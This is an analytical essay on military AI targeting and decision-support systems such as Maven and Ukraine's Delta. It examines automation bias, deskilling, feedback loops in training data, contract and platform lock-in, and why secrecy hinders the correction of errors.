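A feedback loop can also operate without retraining. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the Maven system can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that US forces in that war were also using AI tools for battle damage assessment. An error in an assessment could therefore affect the next target list on the same day.

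Maven's users can check AI labels, order strikes and watch the effects in a single interface, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That would make strike results easy to collect as training data, but CSIS does not report that anyone uses them this way. A user's approval of a label might sometimes be weak evidence that it is correct. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. If developers treated those clicks as confirmations, the next version would learn mostly from the previous version's guesses.

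The Pentagon has also considered letting AI companies train models on classified data, which could include battlefield assessments. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models could previously read such data but not learn from it.

Ukraine is the clearest public case of combat data feeding later models. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights already train the software that detects targets in Delta, the country's battle-management system. The data include film of strikes and of targets trying to escape, according to DroneXL (2026), so some of it records how people behave once a drone is attacking them. Fedorov's statement does not establish whether Delta's detections also determine where the drones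 fly next. If they do, the software's output affects the data that later versions learn from.

Other countries may inherit the gaps in this data. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that Ukraine has given allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of drone footage. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) adds that Britain is considering using the data for decision support as well. Drone crews presumably flew where they expected to find Russian forces. To correct for that, British developers would need records of where the drones flew and found nothing, which annotated pictures of tanks do not contain.

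## How reliance on recommendations wears away the ability to check them

An analyst who inspects every flagged vehicle can keep a tool's mistakes off the target list and out of the next version's training data. This safeguard works only while analysts take the time to check and still know how to do it. Automation bias, miscalibrated trust and loss of skill can each weaken it, and because they have different causes, a measure that reduces one may not reduce the others.

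Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a user follows wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms that a fuel tanker is a launcher because the launcher tool flagged it. In an error of omission, a user fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when nobody searches a valley where the tool flagged nothing.

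Trust is well calibrated when a user's belief about a tool's reliability matches its actual reliability. Trust can be too high or too low. One form of low trust is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine does better. Users also don't always act on what they believe about a tool. An analyst may know exactly how often it fails and still skip the checks because 100 alerts remain and the shift ends in an hour.

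Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A warning may persuade an analyst who is biased toward the system's recommendations to look harder, but an analyst who has lost the skill can look hard and still miss a launcher.

### From fewer checks to dependence on the tool

These problems can form a sequence. In a hypothetical army, 40 analysts use the launcher tool, which finds 18 of the 20 launchers in each day's imagery. Once a week they also search the imagery by eye and find 17. The check rarely seems necessary, so their supervisors drop it. The analysts get out of practice, and the army later moves 30 of them to other work.

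| Stage | Analysts | Tiles they can search in a day | Launchers they would find without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly search by eye continues | 40 | 10,000 | 17 |
| Search stops and skill declines | 40 | 10,000 | 12 |
| Army reassigns 30 analysts | 10 | 2,500 | 3 |

The tool finds 18 launchers a day at every stage, so the army's performance reports show no decline. The loss appears only when the tool fails, perhaps because an enemy jams its data link. Most of the loss comes from the staff cuts, since ten analysts who had kept their skill would still find only about four launchers. Reversing the reliance on the tool also becomes harder at each stage. At the second stage, the army could restore the weekly search by using some of the analysts' time, but at the third it would have to find and train 30 people.

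An analyst's trust in a tool can rise even if the tool doesn't improve. Suppose one alert in ten is wrong. An analyst who carefully examines 100 alerts finds ten errors. Later the analyst examines only 20 of every 100 and finds two. If the analyst remembers this as two errors in 100 alerts, the tool seems to be right 98 per cent of the time, which appears to justify checking even less.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) presents a general theory of AI use in which users move between careful checking and near-automatic acceptance according to how competent the system seems, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila expects users who value quantity over accuracy to settle into acceptance, because they discover hidden errors late or tolerate them. Users who care more about accuracy tend to keep checking when the stakes are high.

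### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how the public uses advice in a simple military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

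After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

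Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People in the middle of the index were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice, with a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent at the bottom and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

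Self-confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. People who know they have lost a skill might therefore rely on the tool even more, though the experiment did not follow participants long enough to observe this.

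The advice was sometimes right, so the curve shows how much people relied on it but not how often they were wrong to do so. Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring how well people used the advice by looking at participants who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of changed answers that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

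The experiment also compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot show that a given officer would move along the curve with training. The top end of the curve is especially uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. No participant faced real danger or consequences. Still, the curve is a reason for caution about short introductory courses, which might make staff familiar enough with a tool to trust it but not enough to spot its failures.

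Reliable tools may produce more automation bias than this experiment could detect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The launcher tool could therefore become harder to supervise as it improves, because analysts would see its errors too rarely to expect them.

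### Newer studies of cadets and officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

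The cadets' trust was also better calibrated. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to think that AI is more accurate than people.

West Point teaches cadets about AI and combat decision-making, which may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, averaging 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but neither factor predicted errors by itself. Cadets may also differ from other students in ways that the survey did not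 measure.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. This figure probably overstates distrust. Participants received correct advice in about half the trials, so 45 per cent of all trials means that they kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those cases. Many had presumably chosen the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in an initial answer.

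The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always saw a picture before any advice arrived. But an analyst using the launcher tool may never open the tiles it did not flag. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and reassuring results may not carry over either.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, was a larger study in a more realistic setting. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced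 this aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

This is the strongest evidence here against the assumption that soldiers will do whatever a machine recommends. But people may take more care when an experiment asks them to consider individual decisions than when they work in a headquarters that must get through hundreds in a night. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. An army would need to test whether explanations help its analysts reject wrong advice as well as accept right advice.

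Senior officers' views of AI also appear conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey included a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to estimate how much each affects people's answers. The officers' trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations together. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming people with machines in a hypothetical war against a major adversary.

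Both sets of results concern attitudes, which may not predict what an officer does when tired and under pressure from a commander. They also predate the war with Iran, in which US forces have used such tools heavily. And an army may depend on a tool even if its analysts distrust it. If the army in the example reassigns 30 of its 40 analysts, the remaining ten may distrust the launcher tool but have no other way to search the imagery.

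### The Patriot accidents and the *Vincennes*

The American Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people on friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a complicated cascade of human and machine failures, including failures in the system's automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An automated decision aid made an error, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to a launch.

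The default settings matter because the organisation chose them. A crew member who follows standing procedure may not be personally inclined to trust machines too much. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction: if official procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior leaders who approved those procedures are responsible. Teaching operators about automation bias would not correct such a procedure.

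The same question applies to reports that operators reviewed Lavender's targets in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think these early reports were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, an inquiry should examine the commanders' rules before the operators' psychology.

The Patriot accidents show how organisational habit can weaken human checks, but they do not establish that the crews had lost a skill. Establishing that would require comparing how well crews identified aircraft by hand before and after a long period of automatic operation.

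Too little trust in a system can be just as deadly as too much. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement. A general instruction to distrust machines would not have helped.

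### Loss of judgement and time saved

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that AI can wear away commanders' judgement even when its advice is good. Both teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College. They draw on Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to work out what is right in a particular situation. People acquire it through habit, by making decisions and reflecting on them. A commander who repeatedly defers to software also forms a habit, and Ringquist and Thompson call the resulting loss "moral deskilling".

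Ringquist and Thompson are concerned with more than the accuracy of AI advice. If a planning assistant gave better advice than a colonel in nine cases out of ten, following it every time would improve the average decision but leave the colonel with less practice for the tenth case, when somebody has to notice that the advice is wrong. They do not reject AI for this reason, and they add that a commander who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

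Sources that describe this loss of skill offer reasoning rather than measurements, and the evidence on it is much thinner than the evidence on automation bias. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) notes that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but that its effect on human cognition and decision making remains unexplored.

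The case for handing work to machines is that it frees people for harder problems. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the US military's rapid adoption of AI as a way to streamline routine tasks so operators can focus on what matters most. A RUSI paper on trust in AI argues that too many people still do military jobs that technology can do better and faster, and that armed forces give too little thought to what people should contribute instead.

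Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed 20 people to perform comparably to a targeting cell from the Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000 support staff. Other things also changed in the two decades between them, so Maven may not explain the whole reduction. Still, the difference in staffing suggests how hard it could be to return to the old method once the people who knew it have left.

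How much skill analysts lose depends largely on whether routine work teaches them anything. A junior analyst who spends two years looking at ordinary depots may learn to recognise the one that looks wrong. If the launcher tool hides every tile it scores as empty, new analysts never gain this experience. But the army could use the hours saved to have them study decoys and compare difficult cases, which might teach them more than thousands of pictures of empty fields. Supervisors decide whether to use that time for practice, handle more alerts or reduce staff.

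Losing a skill, such as using a slide rule, also matters less if nobody will need it again. A headquarters whose enemy can jam its network or fool its software has a stronger reason to keep people who can work without them.

### The delegation-verification model

Hila extends this argument from individuals to groups by adapting Arthur's payoff equation for competing technologies. Path A here means delegating work to AI with little checking. If n<sub>A</sub> users have taken this path, the payoff to each is:

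U<sub>A</sub>(n<sub>A</sub>) = P<sub>A</sub>(n<sub>A</sub>) / C<sub>A</sub> + r × n<sub>A</sub>

P<sub>A</sub> is the quality of the results, and C<sub>A</sub> is the cost of the process, including mental effort. Their ratio is the quality a user gets for each unit of effort. As in Arthur's model, r is the benefit from each additional user. The main change from his model is that quality depends on the number of users. Quality may rise at first, but beyond a threshold, n<sub>A</sub><sup>†</sup>, it falls because errors spread and people become less able to evaluate what they receive.

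Past this threshold, each new user still adds r to everybody's payoff, so the payoff from delegating keeps rising until the quality lost with each new user, divided by C<sub>A</sub>, exceeds r. Between these two points, results get worse while each user's incentive to delegate grows.

Suppose an army has 80 analysis teams that share their reports. Delegating takes a team 1 unit of effort, and r is 0.1. Quality stays at 20 until 20 teams delegate, then falls by (n<sub>A</sub> − 20)² / 240. Careful checking always gives a quality of 20 but takes 2 units of effort, so a team that checks receives 10 plus 0.1 for every team that checks, including itself.

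| Teams that delegate | Quality of delegated work | Payoff to a delegating team | Its payoff if it alone returned to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| 32 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| 56 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 10.1 |

Quality starts to fall after 20 teams delegate, and the payoff starts to fall after 32 do. Yet a delegating team never does better if it alone returns to checking. Once all 80 delegate, each receives 13, although each would receive 18 if they all checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Hila uses it to describe AI users who neglect verification.

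The equation covers only part of deskilling. It includes users' declining ability to evaluate results in P<sub>A</sub>, but has no term for the effort a team would need to stop delegating. If lost practice raised the effort of checking from 2 to 4 units in the example, a team that stopped delegating while others continued would receive 5.1 instead of 10.1. It would then be harder to stop delegating even if the quality of delegation stopped falling. The equation also makes quality depend on how many people delegate, whereas skills decline over time. A single headquarters could lose its ability to check even if no other unit adopted the tool.

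Hila does not think this outcome is inevitable. Some users care enough about accuracy to keep checking, and discussion within a group can establish a norm that others follow. Institutions can also change the incentives through audits and penalties. A general could remove the dilemma by ordering all 80 teams to check, if the general knows quality has fallen and the teams still have the skill to do so.

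The model concerns AI users in general, and Hila does not test it on any data. The experiments with cadets and soldiers measured whether individuals accepted advice, not whether errors increased as more units delegated. An army could look for the threshold by introducing a tool to different numbers of connected teams and comparing their error rates over several years. It would also need to test how well the teams work without the tool, to tell whether the errors came from lost skill or from mistakes in shared reports.

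## How contracts, budgets and shared data fix a platform in place

Replacing the software an army's analysts use can be very expensive, even if the analysts stay well practised. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to US forces, is a well-documented example of how that expense builds up. It grew out of a small project with temporary funding. By late 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, and NATO had its own version.

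### From an imagery project to a program of record

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen hours a day watching it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018, and Palantir joined soon after.

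Palantir was at first one of many suppliers. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counted at least 21 companies in the project, and some of the people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. The contractor ECS Federal added and dropped companies as the work moved through 90-day cycles of development and testing. At various times the project had two interface developers, two cloud providers and several suppliers of image-recognition software. As Palantir's software became the main interface and workflow tool, the part of the system that every user sees, the company became joint lead contractor with ECS.

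*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with the system in August 2020 and that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. But in 2024 the version the corps used in exercises still had no guaranteed long-term funding.

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend the Maven Smart System prototype from a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport. That September, a separate $99.8 million contract opened the system to every military service, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir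 Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024).

In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's main Maven contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. An Army official told DefenseScoop that the Army expected more demand and wanted to be able to obtain licences faster (*'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract*, 2025). The government may order up to the ceiling but does not have to. The first order under the 2024 contract was for only $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A high ceiling still favours Palantir, because a command can order more Maven licences under an existing contract, while a rival may first have to win a new one.

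On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a US defence programme with its own line in the multi-year budget. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) to Stanley's office and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir. *Palantir Technologies* (Prior, 2026) reported in October that Maven had become a program of record, but cited no official announcement.

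The number of Maven users has grown quickly, though the counts are rough. NGA's director said in May 2025 that it had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. Yet Palantir's chief technology officer had told Congress in 2024 that Maven already had "tens of thousands", so the two were probably counting different things. James Mazol, a Pentagon official, put the total at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The U.S. Marine Corps announced in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) that a new licence gave every Marine access, which doesn't mean that every Marine uses the system.

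Maven has also taken over work from older software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. In Europe, US commanders are developing a version to replace their old common operational picture, the shared map of friendly and enemy forces. These statements do not establish that the Pentagon has switched off the older systems, which could serve as fallbacks if they still run.

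### What the Pentagon would have to replace

Data connections are probably the hardest part to move. A platform's data model defines the kinds of things it can represent, such as units, targets and munitions, and how they relate. Each data source needs an interface that translates its output to fit that model. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, and that many military sensors use their own data formats.

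Suppose an army has 100 data sources and ten tools that each need all of them. Connecting every source directly to every tool takes 1,000 interfaces. Connecting each source and each tool to one central platform takes only 110. If each interface takes an engineer two weeks, the platform cuts the work from 2,000 weeks to 220. But if the army later switches platforms, it may have to repeat those 220 weeks of work. Rules that require open interfaces could reduce that figure.

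Software also needs security accreditation, the formal approval to run on a classified network. Even a product better than Maven could not be used with secret data until officials approved it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a similar difficulty with replacing the Claude language models inside Maven. He said he could not simply turn on other models because integrating them into protected classified systems takes so much work.

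Retraining users may be less of a burden than the size of the user base suggests. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans for a standard eight-hour course for operators. If 100,000 people each took an eight-hour course on a replacement, the total would be 800,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work, but only one working day per person. This estimate leaves out the months in which people would be slower and make more mistakes because the new system is unfamiliar.

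Replacing the workflows built on a platform is harder than teaching users new menus. In Maven, a user can compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike before ordering an attack. Users can also build their own tools without writing code. The Marine Corps now requires units to send situation reports through an app in Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System*. If the Corps left the platform, it would have to move that app or find another way to collect the reports.

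Intellectual property rights affect how much of this work the Pentagon could keep if it changed suppliers. The government buys licences to use Palantir's software, and a licence does not normally allow it to give the code to a competitor. If the Pentagon stopped paying, it would still have its satellite images, but it could lose the software that connects them to everything else. Its right to reuse the data model and the tools that soldiers built would depend on the contract.

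Program-of-record status makes continued funding the default. The designation puts Maven in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the change would "solidify the funding stream". Congress still votes on the money each year and could cut it, but someone would have to argue for removing Maven from the plan. Supporters of a rival system would have to argue for adding it. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system, the Joint Fires Network.

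In his testimony, Stanley described turning Maven into a program of record, even though he blamed older programs of record for delivering software that was obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. He also said that such programs are built for scale rather than speed.

Allies' use of Maven makes it harder for the United States to change platform, in ways the Pentagon does not fully control. NATO bought its version in 2025 without competing bids. A representative justified this partly by saying that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations" (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). NATO's version became fully operational in June 2026, with accreditation for classified networks (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Poland signed a contract for Maven later that year (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland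 picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). If the United States changed platform now, it would have to persuade its allies to follow or pay for software that translates between the two systems.

An ally depends on another country's government as well as on the company. Polskie Radio quoted a security specialist who warned that political changes could restrict Poland's access to American systems and who urged support for Polish or European alternatives.

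### Which costs grow with adoption

Switching costs can be high without increasing returns. If every user needs a day of retraining to switch from Maven, the total retraining time rises with the number of users, but this alone gives the next military unit no reason to choose Maven.

| Source of switching cost | Effect of another unit adopting the platform | Increasing returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Data models and interfaces | Existing users may gain access to the new unit's data | Yes |
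| Security accreditation | Little on an approved network, though approval can make later adoption easier | Weak |
| Trained users | More officers already know the system when they change posts | Yes |
| Workflows | Units can exchange plans and reports without converting them | Yes, if they work together |
| Intellectual property | The supplier's rights stay the same but cover more of the army's work | No |
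| Budget line | Funding depends on decisions by the Pentagon and Congress | Not directly |
| Allied use | The shared map covers more forces | Yes |

The items marked "no" can still strengthen the others. For example, a secure budget pays for more interfaces, and a large user base gives officials a reason to defend the budget. This resembles Pierson's account of politics, in which people who benefit from an arrangement use their position to protect it.

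NATO's justification is the closest thing in Maven's history to direct evidence that adoption led to further adoption, but use by nine countries could also be a sign that the product works. Mazol attributed the growth in 2026 to the war with Iran and to commands wanting the system once they had seen it. Neither he nor Stanley describes a command that preferred another product but chose Maven because neighbouring commands used it.

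For this to be lock-in, a better alternative would also have to exist, and NATO held no competition that might have identified one. The evidence supports only the conclusion that leaving Maven has become more expensive and is likely to become more so.

### The case for a single platform

The Pentagon has good reasons to accept some lock-in. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

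Separate systems also create errors. Stanley has described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If staff made a mistake in 1 per cent of transfers, for example, about 8 per cent of detections transferred eight times would contain an error. A single platform removes most of those transfers. It also lets headquarters discuss the same map, while limiting what each user or ally can see according to rank, role or clearance.

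Officials mention speed more than any other benefit. Stanley says Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. He also says it cut the time to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. His testimony includes no rate of mistaken strikes, so it doesn't show whether the quality of decisions declined.

Probasco reported in a 2024 case study for CSET that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did so with a targeting cell of about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the earlier one, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise.

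The comparison is therefore about how many people are needed to process targets at a given level of efficiency. CSET's summary of *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the result as "artillery firing efficiency". The comparison does not measure whether the targets were correct, and Probasco does not explain how the performance was scored. It also compares exercises, in which units fired at practice targets, with a real war. Company engineers worked alongside the soldiers in these exercises, and Probasco does not say whether the 20 people included them.

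Later versions of the claim are less careful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote in 2026 that 20 people "accomplished targeting work" that had required 2,000 in Iraq, without mentioning in that sentence that the result came from exercises. They use it to argue for similar software in ammunition supply and air planning. The saving could still be large, because even if the corps needed 200 people, that would be only a tenth of the earlier staff.

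The Army's speed goals are another reason to look beyond staff numbers. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that firing units could eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split that work evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Lock-in to older systems

Some writers think the more serious problem is that old organisations keep new tools out. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo imagine a US military in 2040 that fights differently because of AI. In this scenario, some officers run local experiments with the technology, but old command structures and career incentives limit what the military gains from it. The scenario is fiction, though they base it on their historical research. Their main precedent is General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitise the US Army in the 1990s, a change that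 took another generation.

More recent evidence supports part of this argument. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two tasks that AI-based decision-support systems could speed up, ammunition supply and the planning of air operations. In both, they found that the main obstacle was getting access to data rather than writing the software. Individual units kept much of the information needed in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets they had designed themselves. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reports a similar complaint from Stanley that many of the Pentagon's procurement and financial systems were never designed to share data.

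Some of these habits are inertia rather than lock-in, because a commander could order a unit to replace its spreadsheet. The air planning cycle is harder to change. It has been 72 hours long for decades, and the people who prepare aircraft, crews and weapons all organise their work around it. A single squadron would gain little by planning faster than everyone else. The same coordination effect makes Maven more valuable as more units use it, but here it keeps the older method in place.

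Funding can also keep older arrangements in place. When Project Maven shifted from intelligence analysis to artillery, it diverted funds from the intelligence community's original plans, and Probasco found tension between the intelligence and artillery groups.

A new system can overcome such resistance. Maven had a disappointing test in 2020 but had reached every combatant command by early 2026. Palantir had already beaten the established defence contractor Raytheon in 2019 to supply a new tactical version of the Army's main intelligence-analysis system, according to Defense News' *Awash with defense cash, Poland rolls out red carpet* (2025). Jensen and his co-authors could reply that adding software to the same headquarters is the shallow change they warned about. They judge change by whether armed forces create new kinds of units and command arrangements.

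The same army can face both kinds of lock-in at different times. If it has ten separate tools, it can replace any one of them fairly cheaply, but it can't easily replace the whole collection because each tool has its own budget and people who defend it. Moving everything to one platform removes that problem but creates a single, much larger switching cost, and the old tools may no longer be available as a fallback.

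### Dependence on a supplier and persistence of an error

Faults in a platform may be easy to correct even when the platform is hard to replace. In its work with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps dealt with poorly performing algorithms without needing to replace Palantir. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who quickly improved it for different conditions. On other occasions, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

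The programme could also change suppliers for individual parts of the system. Palantir said in 2024 that it would integrate other companies' AI tools into Maven, and it has since demonstrated the platform using detections from an outside system. An army could therefore replace a poor image-recognition model without moving its maps, training courses or data connections.

An error can also persist when an army is free to change suppliers. Suppose the army with the launcher tool rents it by the month and can cancel at any time, but its labelling manual still tells staff to mark fuel tankers as launchers. If the army changes supplier and gives the new company its old labelled images, the new tool will have the same fault because the error is in the army's own data.

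Using one platform can spread errors more widely but make them quicker to fix. A wrong symbol on a shared map may mislead thousands of people at once, but a single correction can reach all of them. With ten separate tools, the mistake might stay in one headquarters, or staff might copy it into the other nine and have to correct it ten times.

Dependence on a supplier becomes an obstacle when only the supplier can correct a fault. An operator who sees a bad detection can reject it or turn off the model. If the fault is in how the platform ranks weapons for a strike, the operator may be able to ignore the ranking but not change how it is produced. The army then has to wait for the company to fix it, and its request competes with those of every other customer. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises had engineers beside them and a new development cycle every 90 days, but most of the platform's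 more than 100,000 users will not have an engineer with them.

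## Why reversal is hard in armed forces, and what happened when it was tried

Companies often replace bad software despite high switching costs because customers are leaving or a court might award damages. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces face much less of this pressure. His paper *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) responds to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions avoid risk and integration is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception, and Sullivan tries to explain why it is one.

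The conditions that he and others describe can block correction by hiding an error, making it more difficult or expensive to fix, or weakening the motive to fix it. An audit may expose a hidden error, but it will not help much if commanders already know about the error and have no reason to act.

### Secrecy and decisions that happen once

Secrecy makes reversal harder mainly by hiding errors. Sullivan points out that when a chatbot invents a legal citation, the judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, applicants sue. But people who survive an air strike usually can't find out whether software recommended it. Classification keeps the relevant data from outside researchers, and the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government withhold evidence from a court, can block a lawsuit. Secrecy also makes systems harder to replace, because any replacement needs approval to run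 on classified networks.

Armed forces can still find some of their own errors. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, which they could only have learned by investigating. But evidence about a strike is often incomplete, and officers have reasons to record a doubtful strike as a success. Secrecy then keeps that record from the people most likely to question it.

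Errors are also harder to detect in systems that advise on rare decisions, because there are few cases to check. Suppose a system that advises on going to war is wrong in one crisis out of ten, and a state faces a crisis every five years. The first bad advice would come after 50 years on average, and there is a 66 per cent chance that the system would give none in the first four crises. If a targeting tool had the same error rate and staff properly checked ten of its targets a day, they would find about one error a day.

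Leaders may not recognise bad advice even when they receive it. Müller and colleagues give the example of a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's reading of enemy troop movements. If no attack follows, leaders may be unable to tell whether the strike prevented one or the enemy never planned one. Leaders also often cannot say in advance what they want from such a system beyond good advice, so investigators have no agreed standard for judging it.

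Investigators can sometimes check the factual claims behind a decision, so Müller and colleagues go too far when they call these failures "unfalsifiable". After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American inspectors looked for the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that intelligence agencies had reported, and did not find them. Their search came too late to affect the invasion, but it showed that the intelligence was wrong.

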